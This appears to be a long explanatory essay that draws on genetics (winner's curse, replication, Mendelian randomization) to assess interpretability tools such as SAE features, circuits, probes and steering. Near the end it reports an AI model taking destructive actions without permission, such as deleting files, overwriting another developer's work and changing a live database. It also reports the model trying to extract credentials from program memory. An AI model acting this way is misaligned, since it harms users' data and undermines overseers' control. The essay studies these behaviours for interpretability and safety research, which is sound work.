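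One reason, which follows from the sample-size formula, is that a p-value depends on the share of variation explained, which combines the size of an effect with how often it occurs. Suppose a model deceives someone in 10% of transcripts when neither of two features is active. Feature A is active in 20% of transcripts and raises the rate to 14%. Feature B is active in one transcript out of 1,000 and raises the rate to 50%. Feature A explains about 0.27% of the variation and feature B about 0.18%, so A ranks higher although its effect is one tenth as large.

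A weak association can also lead to a powerful intervention. Common variants near the gene HMGCR change cholesterol levels only slightly, but statins, which block the enzyme the gene encodes, often lower LDL cholesterol by 30% or more. Steering OpenAI's toxic persona feature also had a larger effect than its rank by activity suggested.

Specificity matters most when researchers want to change a behavior. Wainschtein and colleagues found that about 8% of their significant variants were associated with at least two of the 34 traits, and one variant in the gene SLC39A8 was associated with 14. A drug aimed at such a gene could have many side effects. Similarly, a feature for fiction might be strongly associated with deception because characters in stories lie, but suppressing it would damage the model's ability to write stories. Geneformer's largest hub, labeled "negative regulation of gene expression",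 had 2,138 connections, so removing it changed many other things in the model.

Researchers should therefore report each leading feature's importance and specificity along with its p-value. They can measure importance by steering the feature by a standard amount and recording how much the target behavior changes. The feature is specific if the same steering has much less effect on a fixed set of unrelated behaviors, such as answering factual questions and following formatting instructions. Interpretability researchers can run this test on every feature on a short list, while geneticists usually have to estimate a gene's importance from rare variants that happen to exist.

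### Measuring how concentrated a behavior is

The sample-size formula applies unchanged to AI models if the prompts are independent, but we can't assume that model behaviors generally depend on a very large number of small effects, as extremely polygenic traits do. The evidence from models ranges from six neurons for the word after "an" to predictions that no group of 128 neurons could explain. Nobody has yet made a comparable count for deception or sabotage in long tasks.

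Researchers could measure how widely a behavior is spread by plotting how well the best 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 features predict it, as a share of the limit set by how much the behavior varies across repeated attempts at the same prompt. They would choose the features on one set of prompts and test them on another, then repeat the test with neurons in case the dictionary had split a broad feature into several narrow ones. If ten features came close to the limit, fine-mapping and steering would be worth the effort. If accuracy was still rising at 1,000, a probe would be more realistic, and a list of the "top ten deception features" would leave out most of what predicts deception.

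## Inflated effects and repeat studies

Researchers who choose features on one set of prompts need to test them on another, even if every chosen feature has a real effect. Each estimated effect includes some random error, and the largest estimates are usually too high because of that error. They therefore tend to shrink when someone measures the effects again. Geneticists call this the winner's curse.

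### How a threshold inflates effects

Suppose a variant's true effect is four standard errors from zero. The GWAS threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ requires an estimate of at least 5.45 standard errors, so the variant passes only if random error adds 1.45 or more. That happens about 7% of the time. The estimates that pass follow a bell curve with its left side cut off, as Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, explain. Their average is

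$$4 + \frac{\phi(1.45)}{1 - \Phi(1.45)} = 4 + \frac{0.139}{0.074} \approx 5.9$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ the area to its left. Studies that detect this variant therefore overstate its effect by nearly half on average. The problem is worst for effects that a study can barely detect:

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Overstatement |
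|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.8 | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.9 | 47% |
| 6 | 71% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 8.0 | 0.2% |

With four times as many people, the variant would move from 4 to 8, and the overstatement would almost disappear. But a larger study can also detect weaker variants, so some of its findings will again be close to the threshold.

Forde and colleagues measured the winner's curse by splitting the UK Biobank into random halves of about 166,000 people and running a GWAS in each. If the significant estimates from one half were unbiased, about 50% of them would be smaller in the other half. For body-mass index, 71% were smaller in one comparison and 80% were smaller when the halves were swapped. For height, which has many more strong associations, the shares were 64% and 68%.

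For type 2 diabetes, the figures were 6% and 100%. Only 31 variants had passed the threshold in one half and 76 in the other, and most were neighbors in linkage disequilibrium, which share the same random error. The 31 variants may therefore amount to only one or two independent results. Similarly, ten similar features in a language model that replicate together may be one finding.

Inflated estimates also lead researchers to plan repeat studies that are too small. Suppose they believe the estimate of 5.9 and recruit a quarter as many people for the repeat. They would expect an 84% chance of passing p < 0.05, but with the true effect of 4, the chance is only 52%.

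### Correcting the estimates

The simplest remedy is to choose variants in one group of people and estimate their effects in a new sample, because the luck that got a variant chosen doesn't carry over. Many studies then average the two estimates to gain precision, which brings some of the bias back. Splitting one sample in two avoids recruiting more people but leaves fewer for the search.

Shrinkage corrects the estimates without a new sample by pulling each one toward zero. One version, which Forde and colleagues review, uses a result called Tweedie's formula:

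$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz} \log p(z)$$

Here μ is the true effect in standard errors, *z* is the estimate, and *p*(*z*) describes how common each value of *z* is across all the variants. Large positive values are rarer than small ones, so the slope there is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. The formula requires the results for every variant, including those that missed the significance threshold. When Forde and colleagues compared methods on six real datasets, the two best reduced the average squared error by more than 29%. Methods that corrected each variant separately often overcorrected, and in five of the six datasets at least one of them was worse than no correction.

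Shrinkage can also show when luck isn't the whole explanation. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, start from a simple case in which the original study and the repeat are the same size. If true effects have a variance of σ² in units of squared standard errors, the expected result of the repeat is

$$E[z_2 \mid z_1] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 1}\, z_1$$

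where σ_c² is the variance of false effects specific to the first study, for example from confounding. With σ² = 4 and no such effects, a *z* of 6 should fall to 4.8. With σ_c² = 3, it should fall to 3. They applied the model to 100 published GWAS and found very different amounts of confounding. In a study of height in African American women, only 18% of the variants replicated, far fewer than the winner's curse could explain.

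Pooling studies reduces inflation because larger samples make each estimate more precise. Geneticists form consortia in which each team runs its own GWAS and shares a table of summary statistics, with the effect and standard error for each variant, so no team has to share participants' DNA. The consortium then averages the effects, giving more weight to the precise ones. If two equally large studies each find a *z* of 4 for the same variant, neither passes the threshold, but the combined *z* is 8/√2, or about 5.7, which does. The consortium can combine the results because a variant's identifier, such as rs429358, refers to the same position in every study.

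### How often GWAS findings replicate

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined all 332 papers that reported a GWAS of a measurable quantity, tried to replicate its findings, and were listed in a large catalog. Only 100 gave enough information to check. Those papers had retested 1,652 independent associations, and 793 (48%) reached p < 0.05 in the second sample. Based on the original effect estimates, the expected share was 91%. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered it to 54%.

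Much of the remaining gap came from papers that had used people of a different ancestry in the repeat study or had overstated the size of the second sample for some variants. In the 39 papers without these problems, the corrected estimates predicted that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 did. This rate of 65% is what one would expect if nearly all of the associations were real and many of the repeat studies were too small to detect them. Small samples cannot explain why the candidate genes for depression failed to replicate, because they were tested in samples large enough to detect their effects.

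A raw replication rate depends heavily on the size of the second study. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues, 2024) compared the UK Biobank with FinnGen, a Finnish collection of DNA and health records, for 679 traits. About 68% of the variants found in the UK Biobank replicated in FinnGen, but only 34% of those found in FinnGen replicated in the UK Biobank. FinnGen had more patients for many of the diseases, so it could detect weaker effects. Pooling the two datasets produced 5,813 associations that neither had found alone.

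Associations that have already replicated once are much more likely to replicate again. *Leveraging molecular-QTL co-association to predict novel disease-associated genetic loci* reports that 60% of 1,212 disease associations from the UK Biobank replicated in FinnGen. *ReverseGWAS identifies combined phenotypes associated with a genotype in GWA studies* looked at combinations of diagnoses, and its associations had first passed a validation sample within the UK Biobank. Of the 551 that could be checked in FinnGen, 94% replicated.

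### What a repeat study changes

"Replication" can refer to several different tests, and a finding can pass one and fail another:

| What changes | In genetics | In a language model | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | New people from the same population | New prompts from the same source | Chance or an inflated effect |
| The population | Another country or ancestry | Another type of prompt, or another model | The link depends on the setting, or confounding produced it |
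| The method | Another statistical test or measure of the trait | Another dictionary or way of scoring features | The result depends on the tool |

Passing one kind of test is only weak evidence that a finding would pass another kind. The chopsticks gene and the supposed selection for height in northern Europe both held up in repeat studies that had the same confounding as the original studies.

### Polygenic scores in new populations

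A polygenic score can lose much of its predictive power when it is applied to a different population. Alicia Martin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2019, when most GWAS participants had European ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* examined scores built from European samples for 52 traits. The scores had 51% as much predictive power in people of South Asian ancestry as in Europeans, 37% as much in people of East Asian ancestry, and 24% as much in people of African ancestry.

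This is partly because a score often relies on a neighbor of the causal variant. Suppose a GWAS picks variant B, which has no effect but correlates at 0.95 with the causal variant A in Europeans. B then captures 0.95², or 90%, of what A would predict. In a population where the correlation is 0.5, B captures only 25%. Frequency also matters, since a variant that is rare in a population explains little of the variation there. Together, these two causes accounted for 82% of the loss in people of African ancestry, but only 34% in East Asian and 25% in South Asian ancestry. The rest must come from other causes, such as differences in environment or in the effects themselves.

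The accuracy of polygenic scores also declines within groups that geneticists usually treat as uniform. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* measured each person's genetic distance from the people used to build the score. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Scores for that most distant tenth were about as accurate as scores for the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients.

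A score's accuracy depends on more than ancestry. In 2020, Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues found that even among white British people in the UK Biobank, the accuracy of some scores depended on age, sex or socioeconomic status. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that genetic distance only weakly predicts how accurate a score is for an individual, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well. How accuracy changes with genetic distance can also depend on the measure of accuracy. For type 2 diabetes, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant as distance increased, while the share of patients whom the score flagged rose.

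A probe that works well on new prompts from the same source may therefore work poorly on prompts from elsewhere, and the differences that hurt its performance may not be the ones researchers first think of. For example, a deception probe might work equally well in English and French but fail on long prompts.

### The winner's curse in a feature search

Suppose researchers steer 1,000 features, each of which makes the model give misaligned answers exactly 10% of the time, and grade 50 answers per feature. On average, the highest rate they measure will be about 26%. On new prompts, that feature's rate will fall back to about 10%. Adjusting the steering strength for each feature and keeping the best result adds another round of selection.

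Correcting the inflated estimate takes little compute. Grading 2,000 new answers for the winning feature would add only 4% to the 50,000 already graded and measure its rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Selection can also change which parts of a model researchers find, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) shows for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is supposed to produce a behavior. Researchers score each connection by activation patching, which means replacing the activity passing along it with its value from a contrasting prompt and measuring how much the output changes. They average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

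In GPT-2 Small, the exact score of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. Exact scores take too long to compute for large models, so most researchers use faster approximations. With one such approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Méloux and colleagues then studied three tasks: choosing a year later than one in the prompt, identifying who receives something in a story, and making a verb agree with its subject. They created 100 datasets for each by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in every one. They also tried newly generated datasets. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1:

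| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Recipient | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Recipient | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Recipient | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 |

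The average overlap was 0.56 for resampled prompts, 0.79 for new datasets, and 0.80 for rephrased prompts. Two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them at an overlap of 0.56 and about 18 at 0.79. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to call a circuit stable. Only the circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small meets that standard.

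Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This is odd because the two procedures should produce similar amounts of random variation if the datasets are the same size, so they may have differed in some other way. The circuits from resampled prompts were also often poor. For the recipient task in Llama 3.2 1B, their answers differed from the full model's 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches that failed to find a good circuit.

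Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the prompts. For the later-year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. Six gave circuits with almost the same error (19–20%), but two of those overlapped with the typical circuit by less than 0.1. A low error therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one.

The circuits still came from a small common set of connections. Across 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 Small, with many settings varied, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a few in more than 80%. Reporting how often each connection appears would be more informative than publishing one circuit.

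### Probes and steering on new prompts

Explanations that fit the original prompts equally well can differ in how well they fit new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that circuits and SAE methods often fail to generalize.

Probes have had mixed results on new kinds of data. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained a deception probe on simple statements a Llama model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. The probe ranked a deceptive response above an honest one at least 96% of the time, but the team still considered it too weak to be a robust defense. The hallucination probe, by contrast, barely worked outside biomedicine, so one successful transfer is little evidence that the next will succeed.

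Steering has a similar record. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many steering directions still worked when the prompts changed. For several concepts, however, a reasonable change in wording made steering fail, and its effect varied widely in size even among prompts similar to the originals. An average effect can therefore hide prompts on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. A repeat study should report results separately for each source of prompts, as geneticists now do for each ancestry.

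### Training the dictionary again

SAEs add a source of variation that a GWAS doesn't have, because a different random start can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

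To compare them, Paulo and Belrose had to match the features, since feature 500 in one SAE has no connection to feature 500 in the other. Each feature has two directions, one that determines when it is active and one that it adds to the rebuilt activations. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For each of the two types of direction, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

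By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words, so a researcher with only that second SAE would not have the citation feature to test.

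Later work is less discouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 42%, because the model and dictionary differed and the matching rule was looser. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often.

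Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same range of directions in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can divide up the same set of directions differently, just as a surveyor can describe a location by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. If a behavior depends on that set, a test of the whole group could replicate even if no single feature does.

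Rare features are more often unstable. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. This matters for safety because features for sabotage and deception are probably rare.

More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but the usual quality checks are a poor guide to how much data they need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference at preserving the model's predictions, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

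### Matching features across dictionaries and models

An interpretability consortium would need to know that two teams' features are the same before averaging the features' effects. Similar directions don't prove that they are, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched features do. Li worked with vision models, which turn images into lists of numbers, and trained five SAEs in each of three settings. For each pair of matched features, Li removed one feature, separately removed the other, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ₁ and δ₂:

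$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions. Li could also predict the outcome from what the two features added at the layer where they were removed, and was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first test. This check takes less compute, so researchers could use it first and run the full test only on the features they care about. Nobody yet knows whether the same pass rates hold for language models.

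Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features, and training rewards them for activating the same features on the same text. The shared dictionary reconstructed 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate SAEs did. The correlation between a feature's activity in one model and its activity in another was 1.8 times as strong as when separate SAEs were trained and then matched.

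Some of this agreement is a direct result of the training, so a better test is whether a feature does the same thing in each model. Steering a shared feature pushed all four models toward the same concept, but scores for how strongly each feature affects the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the features have similar meanings across models but only partly similar effects.

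Researchers can add new models to such a dictionary later. Ognev and colleagues added several by training only a new encoder and decoder for each, without changing the existing features or labels. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar system with 32 features active at a time. On the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or about 60% of all the features active in either model. This also held for a model that wasn't used to train the dictionary.

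### What carries over

Testing on new data carries over better than any other remedy from genetics, because new prompts are much easier to get than new participants. Researchers should choose features, steering strengths and cutoffs on one set of prompts, fix them, and report effects only from another set. They should also test on prompts from sources they didn't use in the search, since effects can disappear for reasons other than the winner's curse. Shrinkage works for features too, if researchers publish the effect and standard error of every feature they tested, including the failures.

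However, testing one model on millions of prompts still produces data about only that model. Each person in a GWAS is a separate case, but for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested. Models trained on similar data also aren't fully independent.

Interpretability teams can easily copy the consortia of genetics only when they study the same model. They can then pool results for its neurons, or agree on one public dictionary of features, much as geneticists use the same DNA chip. They can also retrain the dictionary to check that the main findings don't depend on it. Teams studying different models can match features well enough to suggest which to test next, but the effects of matched features agree only in part, so teams can't yet average them as if they came from one genetic variant.

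## From association to cause: what experiments on networks add

A feature may be associated with a behavior on new prompts and in retrained dictionaries without influencing it, so researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behavior changes. Geneticists can rarely run the equivalent experiment in people, and they have often taken a decade or more to get from an association to a cause. The first experiment on a neural network may take only minutes.

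### From the FTO region to two distant genes

In 2007, geneticists linked a group of variants inside the FTO gene to obesity. This is still the strongest association between a common variant and body-mass index. People with two copies of the risk version have about 1.7 times the odds of obesity and an average of 3 kg more fat than people with none, according to *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* (Bjune, Laber and colleagues, 2025).

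FTO itself was the obvious candidate, and experiments on mice seemed to confirm it. Mice without the gene stayed lean, while mice with extra copies ate more and became obese. But the variants lie in introns, stretches of a gene that cells cut out before using it to make a protein, and the risk version didn't seem to make FTO more or less active. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* describes FTO as a bystander. The mouse experiments showed that changing FTO can change body weight, but not that the variants act through FTO.

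In 2014, geneticists found that the DNA folds so that the region touches IRX3, a gene about 500,000 letters away. The variants were linked to IRX3's activity in human brain tissue, but not to FTO's. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25–30% less than normal mice.

Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, tried to work out the whole chain of causes. They started with 89 common variants that are closely correlated in Europeans. Data on 127 cell types showed that an unusually long stretch of the region acts as regulatory DNA in fat-cell precursors. In these precursors, IRX3 and a nearby gene, IRX5, were about twice as active in people with the risk version. The difference didn't show up in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a minority.

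The team then tested the chain one link at a time:

1. They made IRX3 or IRX5 less active in cells from people with the risk version, and the cells produced seven times as much heat. Cells that burn less energy as heat store more of it as fat.
2. They made the two genes more active in cells from people without the risk version, and heat production fell by a factor of eight.
3. They searched the 89 variants for one that disrupts a DNA pattern shared by many species. The best candidate was rs1421085, where changing a T to a C stops a protein called ARID5B from binding and holding the two genes back.
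4. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the C back to a T in a patient's cells. Both genes became less active, and heat production rose sevenfold.

This is strong evidence about fat cells in a dish, but the effect on a whole animal is less clear. In *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* (2021), Laber, Forcisi and colleagues deleted 82 letters of DNA around the matching position in mice. Male mice on a high-fat diet gained slightly less weight, but the researchers detected no effect on weight in females or in mice on a low-fat diet. In the males, the deletion made Irx3 less active in precursor cells from fat under the skin, but more active in those from fat deeper in the abdomen.

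Geneticists were still arguing about how the association works eighteen years after they found it. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports that IRX3 helps fat cells become the kind that produces heat, the opposite of the 2015 result. Bjune's team, which includes members of the 2015 team, suggests that the results conflict because completely removing IRX3 almost stops precursors from becoming fat cells, which can hide any effect on heat production.

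### From fetal hemoglobin to an approved therapy

The search for genes that control fetal hemoglobin went much better. Hemoglobin carries oxygen in red blood cells. In sickle cell disease, a mutation in the gene for part of adult hemoglobin makes these cells stiff and crescent-shaped. Fetal hemoglobin, which the body mostly stops making after birth, prevents this. Patients who still make a lot of it as adults have milder symptoms.

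The first GWAS of fetal hemoglobin, in 2007, included only 179 people. According to *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies*, the researchers chose people in the top and bottom 5% for how many of their red cells contain fetal hemoglobin. They found a link with BCL11A, a gene known for its role in immune cells and brain development. *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease* reports that nobody had recognized that the gene affected hemoglobin, so a candidate-gene study would probably have missed it. Later experiments showed that BCL11A turns fetal hemoglobin off.

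A study this small could succeed because the effects are unusually large. Variants in BCL11A and two other regions explain up to half of the heritable variation in fetal hemoglobin (Tardif, Saby and colleagues, 2026, *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease*).

Switching off BCL11A in every cell would be dangerous because immune cells and neurons need it. But most of the associated variants lie in a stretch of regulatory DNA, called an enhancer, that works only in developing red blood cells. The GWAS had therefore pointed to a place where an edit could raise fetal hemoglobin and leave the gene working in other cells.

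In the therapy, called Casgevy, doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, cut the enhancer with CRISPR and return the edited cells after chemotherapy has cleared space for them. The FDA approved it in 2023, 16 years after the first association. In the trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least 12 consecutive months without a severe pain crisis. There was no control group, but every patient had previously had at least two such crises a year.

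Casgevy leaves the disease-causing mutation in place and changes a gene on a different chromosome. Its developers didn't need to know every step between the edit and the result. *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* describes a recent study of how cutting BCL11A's enhancer silences the gene, apparently by disrupting DNA loops that keep it accessible.

### Mendelian randomization

Geneticists never run experiments like these on most associations, so they often use inheritance as a natural experiment. Suppose doctors want to know whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. People with high and low LDL also differ in diet, income and smoking, so comparing them directly is unreliable. But parents pass on one version or another of a cholesterol-related variant by chance, so children who inherit the version that lowers LDL resemble patients randomly assigned to take a cholesterol drug in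 a trial.

This method is called Mendelian randomization. In its simplest form, it divides one GWAS effect by another:

$$\text{effect of LDL on disease} = \frac{\text{effect of variant on disease}}{\text{effect of variant on LDL}}$$

If a hypothetical variant lowers LDL by 0.1 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.05, the estimated effect of LDL on the log odds is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 per unit. Lowering LDL by a full unit would then cut the odds of disease by about 39%.

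The result is valid only under three assumptions:

- The variant really does affect LDL.
- Nothing else, such as ancestry, makes the variant and the disease vary together.
- The variant affects the disease only through LDL.

Researchers can check the first assumption directly, and family studies help with the second. The third is the hardest to defend because many variants affect several traits. Researchers often test it by using many variants that change LDL in different ways and checking whether the resulting estimates are similar.

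Mendelian randomization has corrected at least one plausible belief, that raising HDL, or "good" cholesterol, prevents heart attacks. People with more HDL do have fewer heart attacks, but in 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that a variant that raises HDL did not lower the risk. Several drugs that raise HDL have also failed in trials.

Interpretability researchers can steer a feature themselves instead of relying on natural randomization. This satisfies the first two assumptions, but the third can still fail because a model's features overlap. Suppose the directions of features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 units along A also adds 3 units along B. If a unit of B affects the behavior four times as much as a unit of A, more than half of A's apparent effect comes from B.

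Geneticists usually can't stop a variant from affecting a second trait, but researchers working on a network can hold feature B at its original value while they steer feature A, as long as they know about B.

### Average effects and mechanisms

Even a valid estimate describes only what Madole and Harden call a "shallow" cause, because it doesn't explain how the effect comes about or how it differs between people. They add that such a cause works only as part of a complicated system, but argue that knowing about it is still useful. For example, psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works.

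A steering result can be shallow in the same ways. If steering a feature raises the rate of deception from 10% to 20%, the effect may depend on which other features are active, and the result doesn't show what happens between the feature and the lie.

Networks do make it possible to study the differences between cases directly. The effect of a treatment on person *i* is

$$\text{effect}_i = Y_i(\text{treated}) - Y_i(\text{untreated})$$

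where *Y* is the outcome. A doctor can observe only one of the two outcomes, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it at the same time. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without steering and compare the probabilities of each answer. An average rise of 10 percentage points might come from one prompt in ten changing completely or from every prompt changing slightly. In people, these possibilities are hard to distinguish, but in a model a researcher can just look.

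### Activation patching on exact copies

Steering shows what happens when researchers add more of a feature. To investigate why a model answers two particular prompts differently, they can use activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then run the Colosseum prompt with one feature's activity replaced by its saved value.

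To measure the result, they need a score *m* for how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", usually the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The patching effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If *m* is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. An effect of 0% means the patch did not change *m*, and 100% means patching this one feature reproduced the whole difference between the prompts.

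The CRISPR repair of rs1421085 is the closest counterpart in genetics, because it gave one cell the version of a letter that other people carry and left the rest of the genome alone. Other experiments on genes also have close counterparts:

| In genetics | In a network | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking out a gene | Ablating a feature | Does the outcome need it? |
| Making a gene more active | Steering a feature upward | Can more of it change the outcome? |
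| Swapping one version of a variant for another | Activation patching | Does it explain the difference between two cases? |
| Knocking out two genes | Ablating two features | Can one make up for the loss of the other? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that patching results depend on how the experiment is set up. The choice of second prompt matters most. Comparing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one about the Colosseum can reveal features that distinguish the two landmarks, but not features that make the model name a city at all, because those are active on both prompts. Patching scores also vary a lot from one prompt to the next, so a result from a single pair of prompts is weak evidence.

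### Steering destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used steering to study why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions while working as a programmer. Without permission, it did things that were hard to undo, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The experiments used an earlier version of the model, which took such actions more often.

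The researchers collected real transcripts from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from that point many times. They then counted how often it did something destructive. The model was generally less likely to do so if it first wrote out some reasoning.

They then steered a large set of candidates that they expected to matter because of their meanings. Besides SAE features, these included directions for emotion concepts and for personality traits. Three groups had reliable effects:

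| Directions steered upward | Written reasoning | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Rigor, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The directions' names are a poor guide to safety, since they suggest that a peaceful model would be safer than a paranoid one. Anthropic suspects that the positive directions push the model to act immediately, while the other two groups make it stop and think about the risks. Researchers could test this directly by making the model reason before every action and checking whether the emotion directions still have an effect.

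The researchers also compared transcripts without steering, looking at the steps just before a destructive action and the steps before the model paused to reason in otherwise similar transcripts. Positive emotion directions were more active before the destructive actions, and the other two groups were less active. These associations had the same signs as the steering effects, which makes it more likely that the directions matter in ordinary use and not only when someone steers them. However, because the researchers picked these groups from many candidates, the measured effects may be somewhat inflated.

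In another experiment, the association and the steering effect did not match. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. After the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

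A search for associations would probably list this feature as a cause of stealing credentials. But when the researchers strengthened it, the model searched for credentials much less. It often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When they weakened the feature, the model also searched less, but this time because it never considered looking in memory and worked on the task by ordinary means.

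In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature made the bad action more common, while stronger steering made it rarer. Anthropic proposes that such features represent both the action and the idea that it is bad, so a small increase in activity would prompt the action and a large one would prompt refusal. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This evidence is weak, because their cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13.

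A single number can't summarize the effect of a feature like this. Anthropic measured the effect of the emotion directions by subtracting the rate of destructive actions under downward steering from the rate under upward steering. For the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the same calculation could give a result near zero, because steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials. Researchers need to test several steering strengths in both directions and plot the results.

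The feature would still work as an alarm, since it was active while the model did something risky. Removing it permanently would have helped in this transcript but would be riskier, because the feature also seems able to trigger refusals that might be needed elsewhere. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

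### When causes hide each other

The credential experiment changed one feature at a time, as most experiments do. This can give the wrong answer when two features work together or can replace each other. Suppose features A and B are both active in a transcript where the model lies and both inactive in one where it is honest:

| How the features work | Remove one from the lying run | Add one to the honest run |
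|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Still lies | Starts to lie |
| Both are necessary | Stops lying | Still honest |

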